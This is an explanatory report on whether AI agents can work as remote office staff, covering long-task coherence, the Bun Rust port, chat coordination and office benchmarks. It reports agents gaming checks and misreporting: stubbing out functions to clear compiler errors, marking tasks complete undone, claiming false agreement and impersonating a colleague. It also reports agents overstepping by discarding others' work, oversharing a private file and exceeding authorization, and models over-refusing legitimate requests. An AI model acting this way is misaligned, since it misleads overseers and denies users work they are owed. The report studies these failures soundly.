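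The November update includes some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks test judgment more than coherence, but a long project depends on both, because an agent has to recognize when an early decision has turned out badly.

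Data from inside AI companies also suggest much shorter horizons for real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to calculate that agents reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolated from a general index of model ability were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of this difference arises because METR's times are for generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. Accounting for this could reduce OpenAI's gap to about threefold. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

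### Techniques for long runs

Developers usually combine several techniques to keep agents on course. The simplest is a written plan with a progress file, which records what the agent has finished, what comes next and which decisions it has made. The agent reads both when it starts work and updates them when it stops. This works as long as the files are accurate. If an agent marks the packaging quotes as complete after receiving only one, every later session may build on that mistake.

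Long projects also fill the context window, so the harness has to compress what the agent has done so far. Jaye and colleagues' system keeps task changes, plan updates and errors word for word and summarizes routine observations. But nobody can be sure in advance what is routine. A supplier's remark that a discount ends this month may seem unimportant until the agent postpones the negotiation. *Delivery, Not Storage* describes an extreme case in which every planted fact was lost.

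A test checks whether the work meets a requirement, and a checkpoint saves a version that the agent can return to if it doesn't. Together they can stop a mistake from spreading through the rest of the project. But tests can miss problems their designer didn't think of, and an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work the test was meant to check. In preliminary experiments, Jaye and colleagues found that automatic judges agreed with people about 90% of the time when they examined the finished files, but only about 40% when they relied on records of the agent's actions. A test should therefore check the price in the renewal summary itself, because a record that the agent edited the summary is weak evidence that the price is right. Checkpoints have limits too, since restoring an old version of the tracking sheet won't retract an email to a supplier.

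When a session gets cluttered or confused, the harness can start a fresh one with only the plan, the notes and the current task. A fresh session is also useful for reviewing work, because its context doesn't include the reasoning that led to a mistake. But if a handover note says "renew freight first" without giving the reason, the agent in the next session can't tell whether the decision still makes sense. Fresh attempts can also repeat old mistakes. Jaye and colleagues saw agents with no memory of earlier attempts fail repeatedly at the same task.

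Parallel agents can finish a project faster, and each needs only its own part in context. This works best when the parts are independent. If one agent negotiates packaging while another negotiates freight, each might promise its supplier the last of this quarter's budget. A coordinating agent could prevent this, but only if the others report their promises as well as their results.

### CORPGEN: dozens of office tasks at once

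In *CORPGEN* (February 2026), Jaye and colleagues at Microsoft tested what happens when an agent has to handle many office tasks at once. They took 46 tasks from the original OSWorld benchmark, covering word processing, spreadsheets, presentations and combinations of applications. They gave the agent 12 to 46 of these tasks in one continuous session of up to six hours.

They expected more tasks to cause four problems. The context window would fill up with the state of every unfinished task, and the agent might confuse one task's information with another's. For instance, an agent writing two reports might not know which spreadsheet "update the Q4 spreadsheet" refers to. Tasks might also depend on each other in complicated ways, and the agent would have to spend effort deciding what to do next.

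CORPGEN is a system designed to reduce these problems. The agent works from a monthly plan with milestones and a daily plan of 6 to 12 tasks, and it chooses an action in each work cycle. Separate agents handle research and computer use and return only their results, so their intermediate steps don't fill the main agent's context. CORPGEN also stores plans and summaries between cycles, reuses examples of successful work, and skips a task after three failed attempts.

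The researchers ran three computer-use agents with and without CORPGEN. One was UFO2, which operates Windows applications, and the other two were versions of an OpenAI model from March 2025.

| Agent | 12 tasks, without CORPGEN | 46 tasks, without CORPGEN | 12 tasks, with CORPGEN | 46 tasks, with CORPGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI agent | 16.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
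| OpenAI agent with hierarchical planning | 25.0% | 14.1% | 25.0% | 17.4% |

Without CORPGEN, all three agents completed a smaller share of the tasks when they had more to do. With it, two completed roughly the same share and the third declined less. But the numbers of tasks are very small. Without CORPGEN, UFO2 completed one task out of 12 and two out of 46, so the halving of its success rate could easily be due to chance. The time limit may also have contributed to the declines, because it allowed an average of 30 minutes per task with 12 tasks and less than 8 minutes with 46.

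Jaye and colleagues report that adding CORPGEN to UFO2 raised task completion to as much as 3.5 times its previous rate, from 4.3% (two tasks) to 15.2% (seven), when the tasks were grouped by application into four sessions. In another comparison in the paper, with the same grouping, UFO2 completed five tasks alone, so the improvement may be much smaller. The largest gain came from reusing examples of successful work. Adding tools for planning, tracking tasks and reflection did not change the number of tasks completed, although the system already had some planning ability by then.

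The completion rates are also out of date, since agents of late 2026 do far better on individual OSWorld tasks. Nobody has shown whether these newer agents' completion rates would still fall as the load grows. CORPGEN can keep plans over many simulated days, but every reported experiment took place within a single simulated day, so the results are weak evidence about coherence over weeks. The failures resemble those that might occur in a longer project. Some agents drifted away from their goals, some ran out of context despite the summaries, and early mistakes caused later tasks to fail.

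### The Bun port: 535,496 lines in 11 days

A much larger example is Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications that has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, and his team had written it in Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. They kept finding crashes and memory leaks, many of them caused by mistakes that Rust's compiler rejects in ordinary code. But translating the whole program into Rust by hand would have taken about a year.

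In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to do the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there, so he had an interest in the project looking good. Willison (2026) provides some independent evidence that the result works. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the new version of Bun is running on millions of devices.

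Before asking Claude to rewrite the program, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then analyzed how long each piece of data in the program has to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. Sumner tried the process on three Zig files before starting on all 1,448.

He used about 50 workflows, most of them loops with the same basic structure. One agent did a piece of work, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. At the busiest times, 64 agents worked in parallel.

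The agents shared copies of the code, and within two minutes of starting on all the files, some ran commands that hid or discarded others' unfinished changes. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid these commands and divided the agents among four separate copies. Once all the code was written, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became a list of tasks for the agents. Some agents then made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

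After the code compiled, the agents worked on failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Bun's tests contain more than a million individual checks, and Sumner merged the new version once they all passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year, or three working years in total. The agents produced 690 million tokens of output, which is roughly 55 years of human work by the conversion in Aschenbrenner's table, 18 times Sumner's estimate. Some of those tokens went into reviews and failed attempts, so token count is a poor measure of how much a project accomplished.

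### How much coherence came from the tests and the supervisor

Much of the project's coherence came from the program that Bun's developers had already written. Sumner wanted the Rust version to have the same structure and behavior as the Zig version, so agents could check the original to see what a function should do. The goal also stayed the same for all 11 days. A company that wanted a new program would have had to make thousands of decisions about what its functions should do during the project, and keep them consistent.

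The tests mattered just as much. They were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. They also let agents work on separate failures without understanding the whole project, since a failing test showed when one agent's change had broken something elsewhere.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output, looked for problems and had Claude edit the workflows. He had known the program since its first line and could tell when agents only appeared to be making progress, as with the empty functions. The agents did work unsupervised for hours at a time. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while Sumner and his team slept. But by then they had a list of errors and a compiler that could check each repair.

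The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. One was a clear failure of coherence. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 as a temporary value and left a comment that a later phase would replace it. No later phase did, and the value passed the reviews and the tests. The maximum number of long filenames that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded this limit and crashed.

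Most of the other regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One would expect this if mistakes are not independent, because a reviewer running on the same model can miss the problem in the same misleading code. The port still succeeded because the team could fix each of the 19 mistakes after merging the code.

No one has repeated the port without Sumner or with weaker tests, so we can't say precisely how much he and the tests each contributed. Gergely thinks a similar project needs a very motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely robust tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who considers Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". The agents deserve credit too, since they made thousands of changes that had to fit together, and the translation probably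 would not have happened without them.

An employer could write a program to check every evening that each contract has a notice date, that renewals above $20,000 have two quotes, and that prices in the tracking sheet match the latest offers. This would catch several of the inconsistencies an agent might introduce over three weeks. But this year's negotiations have no earlier version to compare the work with, and no program can check whether the analyst should have spent the week on freight instead of packaging. Somebody would have to supervise these decisions as Sumner supervised the port, and a manager who did so for most of every day would save little by using an agent.

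## Asynchronous communication with colleagues by chat and email

The renewals analyst can't finish many contracts alone. Suppliers have to send quotes, a lawyer may have to read a clause, and someone with authority has to approve larger renewals. In a remote job, most of this happens through asynchronous communication, meaning chat, email or comments with an unpredictable wait for replies. The head of procurement might answer within the hour, but if she is on leave, the same question could go unanswered until the end of the month.

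Language models already write clear, polite messages. The analyst's job also requires:

- **Finding the right person.** The head of procurement's automatic reply names no deputy, so the analyst has to work out who else can approve a contract.
- **Doing other work while waiting.** A missing freight quote shouldn't hold up the packaging renewal.
- **Noticing the reply.** A supplier may answer an email by phoning the manager, who mentions it in chat.
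- **Following up without nagging.** One reminder two days before a deadline is useful, but one every hour is not.
- **Holding threads apart.** "Yes, go ahead" has to count as approval for the contract it was about and no other.
- **Suiting disclosure to the audience.** The finance director may see every price, but a supplier must not see a competitor's.
- **Reporting status accurately.** "I asked for approval" and "we have approval" lead the manager to different decisions.

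These skills matter among people because remote colleagues can't see who is busy, stuck or annoyed. Some of Microsoft's remote hires in 2020 asked for less help because they didn't like interrupting strangers. An agent has no such reluctance, so it may ask too many questions, which are easy for it to send but can take up a colleague's morning. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on workplace technology and concludes that it rarely fails for purely technical reasons. More often, it fails because its designers misunderstood the social cues and unwritten knowledge that people use to coordinate.

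### Identity, triggers, thread state and permissions

A model does nothing between calls, so it can't wait for a reply as a person does. After the agent sends a question, the harness gives it other work or stops the loop, and some event has to start it again. The event can be a colleague mentioning the agent by name, a reply in a thread it follows, or a timer. Timers are easy to overlook but necessary, because no other event may occur if a colleague doesn't reply.

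When the agent wakes up, it needs to know what it was waiting for. The harness therefore has to store the state of each thread, which for the renewals might look like this:

| Open request | Sent | Work that depends on it | If there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second packaging quote | Monday, by email | Approval of the packaging contract | Remind the supplier on Wednesday, try another on Thursday |
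| Approval of the freight software | Tuesday, in chat | Renewal due on Friday | Ask the operations director on Wednesday who can approve it |
| Meaning of the maintenance amendment | Tuesday, to the lawyer | Notice that may be due next Tuesday | Ask again on Thursday and state the date |

The agent also needs a persistent identity, usually its own account, so that colleagues can mention it, add it to a channel, and see which actions it took. Qadri and colleagues studied Team Agent, an agent at Google that had its own account in chats, shared documents and code repositories. Teams could share a file with it just as they would with a person.

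An agent can use the requester's permissions or those of its own account. Suppose a trainee asks for the freight supplier's confidential price. An agent that borrows the trainee's permissions can't open the contract, so it can't reveal the price. An agent that uses its own account, which can read every contract, has to recognize that the trainee isn't allowed to see the price. But when a supplier replies at night and nobody has made a request, there are no permissions to borrow. Borrowed permissions also vary with the requester, so the same task could succeed for the manager and fail for the trainee.

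Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that works in Slack, a workplace chat application. Administrators decide which tools and data the agent can use in each channel, and its memories stay within those limits. In direct messages, it uses the tools and accounts that the user has connected. Channel permissions are simple to manage, but anyone in a channel can give the agent tasks, so adding a person may also give them indirect access to the data it can use there.

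### When two colleagues give conflicting instructions

Suppose the operations manager tells the agent to renew the packaging contract today, and the finance director tells it to stop all new spending until Monday. A chatbot rarely faces this problem because it has one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that training reinforces the assumption of a single user, since the usual data format has one "user" role and training rewards the model for satisfying one set of preferences. When several people write to the agent, the software typically puts each person's name before their messages and passes everything to the model as if one user had written it.

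Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three kinds of office problem. In the first, several people of different authority give instructions at once. The model has to decide which to accept, then carry them out. The score for the decision is:

F₁ = 2 × (valid instructions accepted) / (instructions accepted + valid instructions)

An agent can score fairly high without resolving any conflicts. For example, if four of six instructions are valid and it accepts all six, it scores 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8.

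The second problem is access control, where the agent guards information such as salaries. Some people have a legitimate reason to ask for it, while others claim an authorization they don't have. In the third, the agent has to schedule a meeting by collecting each participant's availability and tracking who has replied. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Choosing instructions (F₁) | Carrying them out | Protecting restricted information | Serving authorized requests | Scheduling meetings |
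|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 |

The best models usually choose the right instructions when the rules are explicit, but they still do the work less well when people disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when people agreed and 86.8% when they did not. GPT-5.4's low scores may partly reflect formatting, since answers in the wrong format received no credit.

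There is a trade-off between protecting confidential information and fulfilling legitimate requests. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it failed about four in ten legitimate requests, and a finance director who can't get the company's own figures would soon stop using it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but leaked more. Its privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% in the tenth, so a single test question is a poor guide to how it would behave in a long thread.

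Scheduling was the hardest of the three for most of the leading models. GLM-5.3's success rate was 85.2% when participants stated all their constraints at once, but 75.0% when they revealed them gradually, as people tend to do. One older model, Llama 3 70B, reported that everyone had agreed, even though one participant had said they couldn't come.

The rules in this benchmark are simpler than those in a company. Each person has an authority level from 1 to 10, and the person with the higher level prevails. In a company, the finance director outranks the operations manager on spending, but perhaps not on which packaging the factory needs. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on seniority, and say that authority in a real deployment should come from an explicit policy about who owns a decision and who may delegate it. At Google, one user of Team Agent compared it to an intern who gets instructions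 from nine people on the team.

### TheAgentCompany: the first simulated workplace with colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first tests in which an agent had to work with colleagues. Carnegie Mellon University led the project, published it in December 2024 and added newer models in 2025. The benchmark simulates a small software company with its own websites for code, files, project planning and chat. It has 175 tasks from software development, project management, human resources, finance and other office work. Language models play the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities.

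In one task, the agent manages a two-week batch of programming work. It has to move unfinished items to the next batch, notify the people responsible, run a program that measures test coverage, upload a report, and revise it after feedback from a simulated project manager. A task earns points at checkpoints, and the partial score is:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

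In the paper's example, the agent earned 4 of 8 points without finishing and so scored 25%.

The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Xu, Song and colleagues observed that most models struggled with tasks that needed the chat application, and took this as a sign that the models lacked communication skills. But that interpretation is less clear given the scores for the remaining tasks, which are in the last column of the table and were calculated from the paper's other figures.

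| Model | All 175 tasks | 79 tasks that need chat | Other 96 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 29.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 5.1% | 11.5% |

Two of the five models did better on the chat tasks than on the rest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both. It did worst in the browser-based office suite, where it completed only 12.9% of tasks. One agent got stuck because it could not close a welcome message. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the same tasks so that agents could call each application's functions directly instead of using a browser. This raised the results by 13.8 points when the agents received the right functions for each task, and by 5.4 points when they had to search for them.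 The poor results on office work in 2024 were therefore due in large part to trouble using a computer.

Some individual failures do concern communication. One agent asked a simulated colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, and the agent marked the task as complete without contacting her. A person would have understood that they should now contact her. Another agent could not find the person it was supposed to question, so it gave a different user that person's name. If the renewals analyst did this, the records would show that the head of procurement had approved something when somebody else had.

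Agents also had successful conversations. In one, the agent calculated that a department's equipment requests exceeded its budget and negotiated with a colleague to reduce them. In another, it learned that Emily was free on Wednesday and Thursday and Liu only on Thursday, proposed Thursday at 10:30, and got both to confirm.

### Chat and email tests in 2026

The models tested in TheAgentCompany are now well over a year old, and newer tests of office communication show large improvements on short tasks. WorkBench tests agents on jobs such as managing email, scheduling meetings and updating customer records. In March 2024, the best agent completed 43% of the tasks and did unintended harm in 26%, for instance by emailing the wrong person. By June 2026, according to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% and did unintended harm in 2.5%. *WorkBench Revisited*, which ran 24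 models in one harness, also found that the cost of reaching a given success rate had fallen a hundredfold.

An agent that sends sixty messages a week and makes a harmful mistake in 2.5% of them would make one or two such mistakes a week. This estimate is rough because the 2.5% rate is per task, not per message, and the mistakes vary in severity.

Agents score much lower on harder email tasks. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested eight agent configurations on 206 scenarios that combine searching an archive, reasoning about dates, and making changes over several steps. The best one passed 33.5%, even though 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. It could operate the email software, so its failures must have come from finding, understanding or combining the information. The benchmark used one fictional user's mailbox, so the scores may not apply to other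 mailboxes.

*SlackBench* (2026) tests whether agents can follow conversations among several people and connect them to the documents, code and decisions being discussed. People helped create the conversations, which come from simulated academic research projects. The best of 33 models and harnesses was about 80% accurate, and most scored below 66%. Agents did better and used fewer tokens when they searched exported files from the command line than when they used the applications' tool connections.

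These three tests cover reading, writing and acting on messages. An agent can do well on them without having to decide what to do while it waits.

### Gaia2: events that arrive during the work

Real colleagues send messages while an agent is working on something else, but in most benchmarks time stops while the agent thinks. *ARE* (2025), which introduced Gaia2 and the software it runs on, gives the example of Vending-Bench, a simulated business in which time advances only when the agent acts and all new events arrive together each morning.

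*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated clock run while the model generates its answers. The agent uses a simulated phone with 12 applications, including email, chat and a calendar. Before each call to the model, the harness adds any new notifications to the context. These notifications cover only important events, so the agent has to look for minor ones itself.

One group of tasks tests adaptability. For example, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend, and has to change the calendar if she replies with a different time. Another group tests timing. For example, the agent messages the colleagues the user will meet that day to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The table shows the share of tasks that several 2025 models completed.

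| Model | Carrying out instructions | Adaptability | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 got better at everything in the table except timing. It had the best overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the timing tasks because it was still reasoning when the deadline passed. When Froger and colleagues reran the timing tasks without counting the time models spent generating text, GPT-5 completed 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 26.7%, which confirmed that speed was a major cause of the failures.

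For office work, GPT-5's 34.4% with the delay removed is probably more informative than the zero, because a delay of a minute or two rarely matters when a lawyer takes two days to reply. But GPT-5 still failed nearly two thirds of the timing tasks. Some of these failures may be due to the harness, which could take only one action at a time, while some tasks required several within a short period. The models tested all date from 2025, so newer ones are likely to do better.

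A more recent benchmark, *Async-RBench* (2026), uses models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The main agent gives parts of a task to subagents and keeps working while their results come back one at a time. It has to decide whether each result changes its plan, much as the analyst does when a quote comes in. In one experimental condition, the agent must rebuild its plan. But subagents are easier to work with than colleagues, who may take leave, lose interest or need tactful reminders.

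Gaia2 doesn't test tact either. Its designers script the events in advance, so a scripted reply can arrive even if the agent's reminders would have irritated a real person.

### How closely simulated colleagues resemble real ones

Simulated colleagues let researchers repeat the same conversation hundreds of times at low cost. Xu, Song and colleagues checked an early version of the 41 tasks in TheAgentCompany that involved simulated colleagues and found a problem in one run, which they traced to an ambiguous role description and fixed. But even in the published conversation about introductions, the simulated colleague Alex seems to make a mistake, describing Chen Xinyi as a member of the frontend team when the company's roster lists her as the human resources manager.

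A simulated colleague can also be unrealistic without making errors, by always being available and giving complete answers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the user in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did. They were also more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. The language models examined also tended to rate the agent more favorably than people did. The tasks came from a customer-service benchmark, and colleagues may differ from customers, but busy colleagues are unlikely to be more patient than the simulators.

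The choice of simulator also affects scores. Yang and colleagues found that success at scheduling meetings depended on which model played the participants. In one Gaia2 experiment, the agent had to work through other agents that controlled the applications. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 29.3% of these tasks when the other agents also ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, but less than 20% when they used the weaker Llama 4 Maverick.

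Simulation probably makes most agents look better than they would with real colleagues, though not always, because some simulated colleagues are less helpful than people. For example, the marketing manager that Fu and colleagues designed for Trainee-Bench volunteers nothing, whereas a kind manager might notice that a newcomer is confused and offer help.

### Agents in company chat in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Tag in June 2026. A team adds Claude to a Slack channel, and anyone there can mention it to assign a task. Everyone in the channel shares one Claude, so a colleague can take over a conversation someone else started. Claude can schedule work for itself over hours or days, and an optional setting lets it follow up on threads that have gone quiet. Administrators can see a log of everything it did and who asked for it. Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork,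 told Fortune (2026) that those products and ordinary Claude chats are "very single player", whereas everyone in a channel can see and steer Claude Tag's work.

In August, Slack introduced code channels, which give an agent's task its own channel. The agent opens the channel, adds the relevant people and files, posts updates and archives the channel at the end. It inherits the channel's permissions and administrative controls. Slack has since opened the feature to any developer's agent. In Slack's example, an agent investigates an outage at two in the morning, the engineer on call sees that it is examining the wrong service, and a colleague adds what the agent was missing.

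This design could help with two of the harder demands, because each task has its own thread and colleagues can check a status report against the visible record of the agent's work. It doesn't solve the problem of choosing whom to add.

The vendors' evidence is mostly about use. Anthropic reports that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code, but we can't tell from this figure whether colleagues had to correct or chase the agent. Slack reports that GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, opens a code channel in 30% of its sessions, which measures the agent's behavior, not the benefit to the team. Anthropic's product page, *Tag Claude in Slack*, adds testimonials from satisfied customers, but companies have little reason to publish negative ones.

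Qadri and colleagues give a more critical account, though not a fully independent one. Google researchers who had no part in designing Team Agent conducted and analyzed the interviews. Its developers are co-authors, but they saw only the conclusions and anonymous quotations. More than 20 teams used the agent over five months, and it wrote over 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams and deliberately chose some who liked it and some who didn't, so the interviews can show what goes wrong but not how often.

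Several users found the agent useful for summarizing discussions and handling administrative chores, and one called it a "lifesaver". When two people were monopolizing a channel with 1,500 members, the agent suggested they move to a side thread, and another user thought it handled this well. But it often misjudged whom to involve. On one team, it tagged a vice president in 16 software bugs, apparently because it treated everyone connected to the team as someone who works on its bugs.

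The agent also shared too freely. An employee had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in chat that it was looking good. The agent then posted a link to it. Both the agent and the team had permission to open the file, but the employee had not wanted anyone to see it yet.

The developers kept private conversations with the agent out of its context in group chats to prevent one kind of leak. This protected privacy but made the agent less useful. One user compared the agent with a good program manager, who uses what they learn in private to run a project better without repeating it to the group. Some teams didn't trust the agent to do this and moved sensitive discussions about hiring to channels it couldn't see. An agent that people avoid in this way misses some of the information it needs for its job.

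The agent also added emoji reactions in the middle of conversations. On some teams, a reaction means that somebody has seen a message or dealt with it, so colleagues had to work out whether the agent's reactions meant anything. If the renewals analyst carelessly put a thumbs-up under "Can someone tell the freight supplier we're leaving?", colleagues might assume somebody had told the supplier when nobody had.

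Users disagreed about the agent's personality. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and one member trusted it more because it was sociable. Others disliked its jokes and praise. One person said that people will take time to explain something to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful already. This could seriously disadvantage a drop-in remote worker, since new hires learn much of the job from colleagues who are willing to answer questions.

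People's first impressions of an AI teammate may not last. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams that each worked with the same AI teammate in five weekly sessions. Nine teams had a version designed for cognitive help and eight had one designed for support. The students judged the agent's helpfulness by what it did in each session rather than by their earlier beliefs about AI. Teams with the supportive version rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. A company that tried the supportive agent for only a week would have misjudged it, though these are students' impressions from a small number of teams.

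## Judging when to ask and when to act

An agent that can message any colleague still has to decide when to do so. If the renewals analyst asks the manager about every contract, the manager saves no time. If the analyst never asks, a wrong guess will eventually commit the company to a bad contract. There are three different reasons to stop:

- **Missing information.** The analyst doesn't know whether the amendment to the maintenance contract moved the notice deadline.
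- **An unclear goal.** "Don't let us overpay" could mean getting the lowest price, or a fair price from a supplier who delivers on time.
- **Lack of authority.** The packaging contract costs $34,000 a year, and somebody else has to approve it.

When information is missing or a goal is unclear, the agent can weigh the risk of guessing against the trouble of asking. But if it lacks the authority to make a decision, it has to escalate, which means passing the decision to someone entitled to make it, even when it is certain of the answer. For example, an analyst who is certain that the company should renew the packaging contract still can't renew it without approval.

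### Weighing a wrong guess against a question

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking, including the other person's time and any delay. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

p × C > c

Suppose an interruption costs the company $15 of the manager's time.

| Doubt | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected loss from guessing | Decision |
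|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the freight quote include fuel charges? | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | Ask |
| Which of two folders should the summary go in? | 10% | $20 | $2 | Guess |
| The freight quote again, but the agent believes its chance of error is 0.5% | 0.5% (really 10%) | $2,000 | $10 (really $200) | Guess, wrongly |

In the last row, the agent applies the rule correctly but starts from the wrong probability. With these costs, asking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.75%, so the agent must be able to tell a 10% risk from one below 1%. An agent that never considers fuel charges does no better, because it doesn't recognize any risk.

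An answer may also leave some doubt. If there is only an even chance that the manager knows about the fuel charges, asking saves $100 on average instead of $200, which is still well worth the $15 it costs.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

The rule goes back to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

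Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value from 0 to 1. The numbers below are only an illustration.

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If g is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected value of acting is g × 1.0 + (1 − g) × 0.0, or g. Asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants one, and doing nothing has an expected value of 1 − 0.8g. LookOut should therefore do nothing when g is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%.

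The upper threshold follows from the simple rule. An unwanted appointment loses 1 point and a question loses 0.2, so LookOut should ask instead of acting when its chance of being wrong exceeds 20%. The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so LookOut should act even when it is less sure.

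LookOut had an easier problem than an office agent because it only had to judge whether the user wanted to use the calendar, and it had about 1,000 labelled emails to learn from. The renewals analyst has to estimate the chance of many different mistakes, most of which nobody has labelled.

### Batching, other work and reversible steps

The simple rule treats each question separately, but an agent can combine several in one message. Suppose the analyst has three small doubts about a contract, each with an expected loss of $6. None alone justifies a $15 interruption, but one message about all three avoids $18 of expected losses and may cost little more than $15.

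The agent can also lose less time by working on something else while it waits for an answer, though a late reply can still push a contract past its deadline.

A third option is to take a step that is easy to undo. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened a view of the whole week and let the user choose. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. The analyst could draft the maintenance notice without sending it, or request a quote without accepting it. If this cuts the cost of a mistake from $2,000 to $50, a 10% chance of error costs $5 on average, and the analyst can go ahead without asking. The manager can also see from the draft what the analyst has assumed.

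### Decisions that belong to someone else

Suppose the analyst is 99.9% sure that the operations director would approve the packaging renewal, and that a mistake would cost $2,000. The expected loss from going ahead is $2, so under the rule the analyst wouldn't ask the director. But the company requires approval so that a particular person is responsible for the spending, and the analyst's confidence doesn't change who that person is. The director may also know something the analyst doesn't, such as a plan to close the packaging line.

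*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design for controlling agents in companies. It defines escalation as sending a decision to a person, agent or process with more authority and continuing only after a response. An agent therefore cannot treat silence as approval, even when the approver is on leave.

The limits of an agent's authority are often unclear. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that people usually state the result they want more explicitly than who may decide what along the way. They may want the agent to gather information but expect to make the important decisions themselves. For example, an agent told to "keep the renewals under control" can't tell from that instruction whether it may sign anything.

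*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a benchmark built on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. It counts overstepping as harmful even if nothing else goes wrong. For example, an agent might add a reaction to its own proposed code change without permission. The reaction may do no damage, but whoever delegated the work can no longer assume that the agent will stay within the assignment. Only two of the kinds of situation used to tempt agents into overstepping are malicious, and the rest reflect ordinary pressures that can arise in delegated work.

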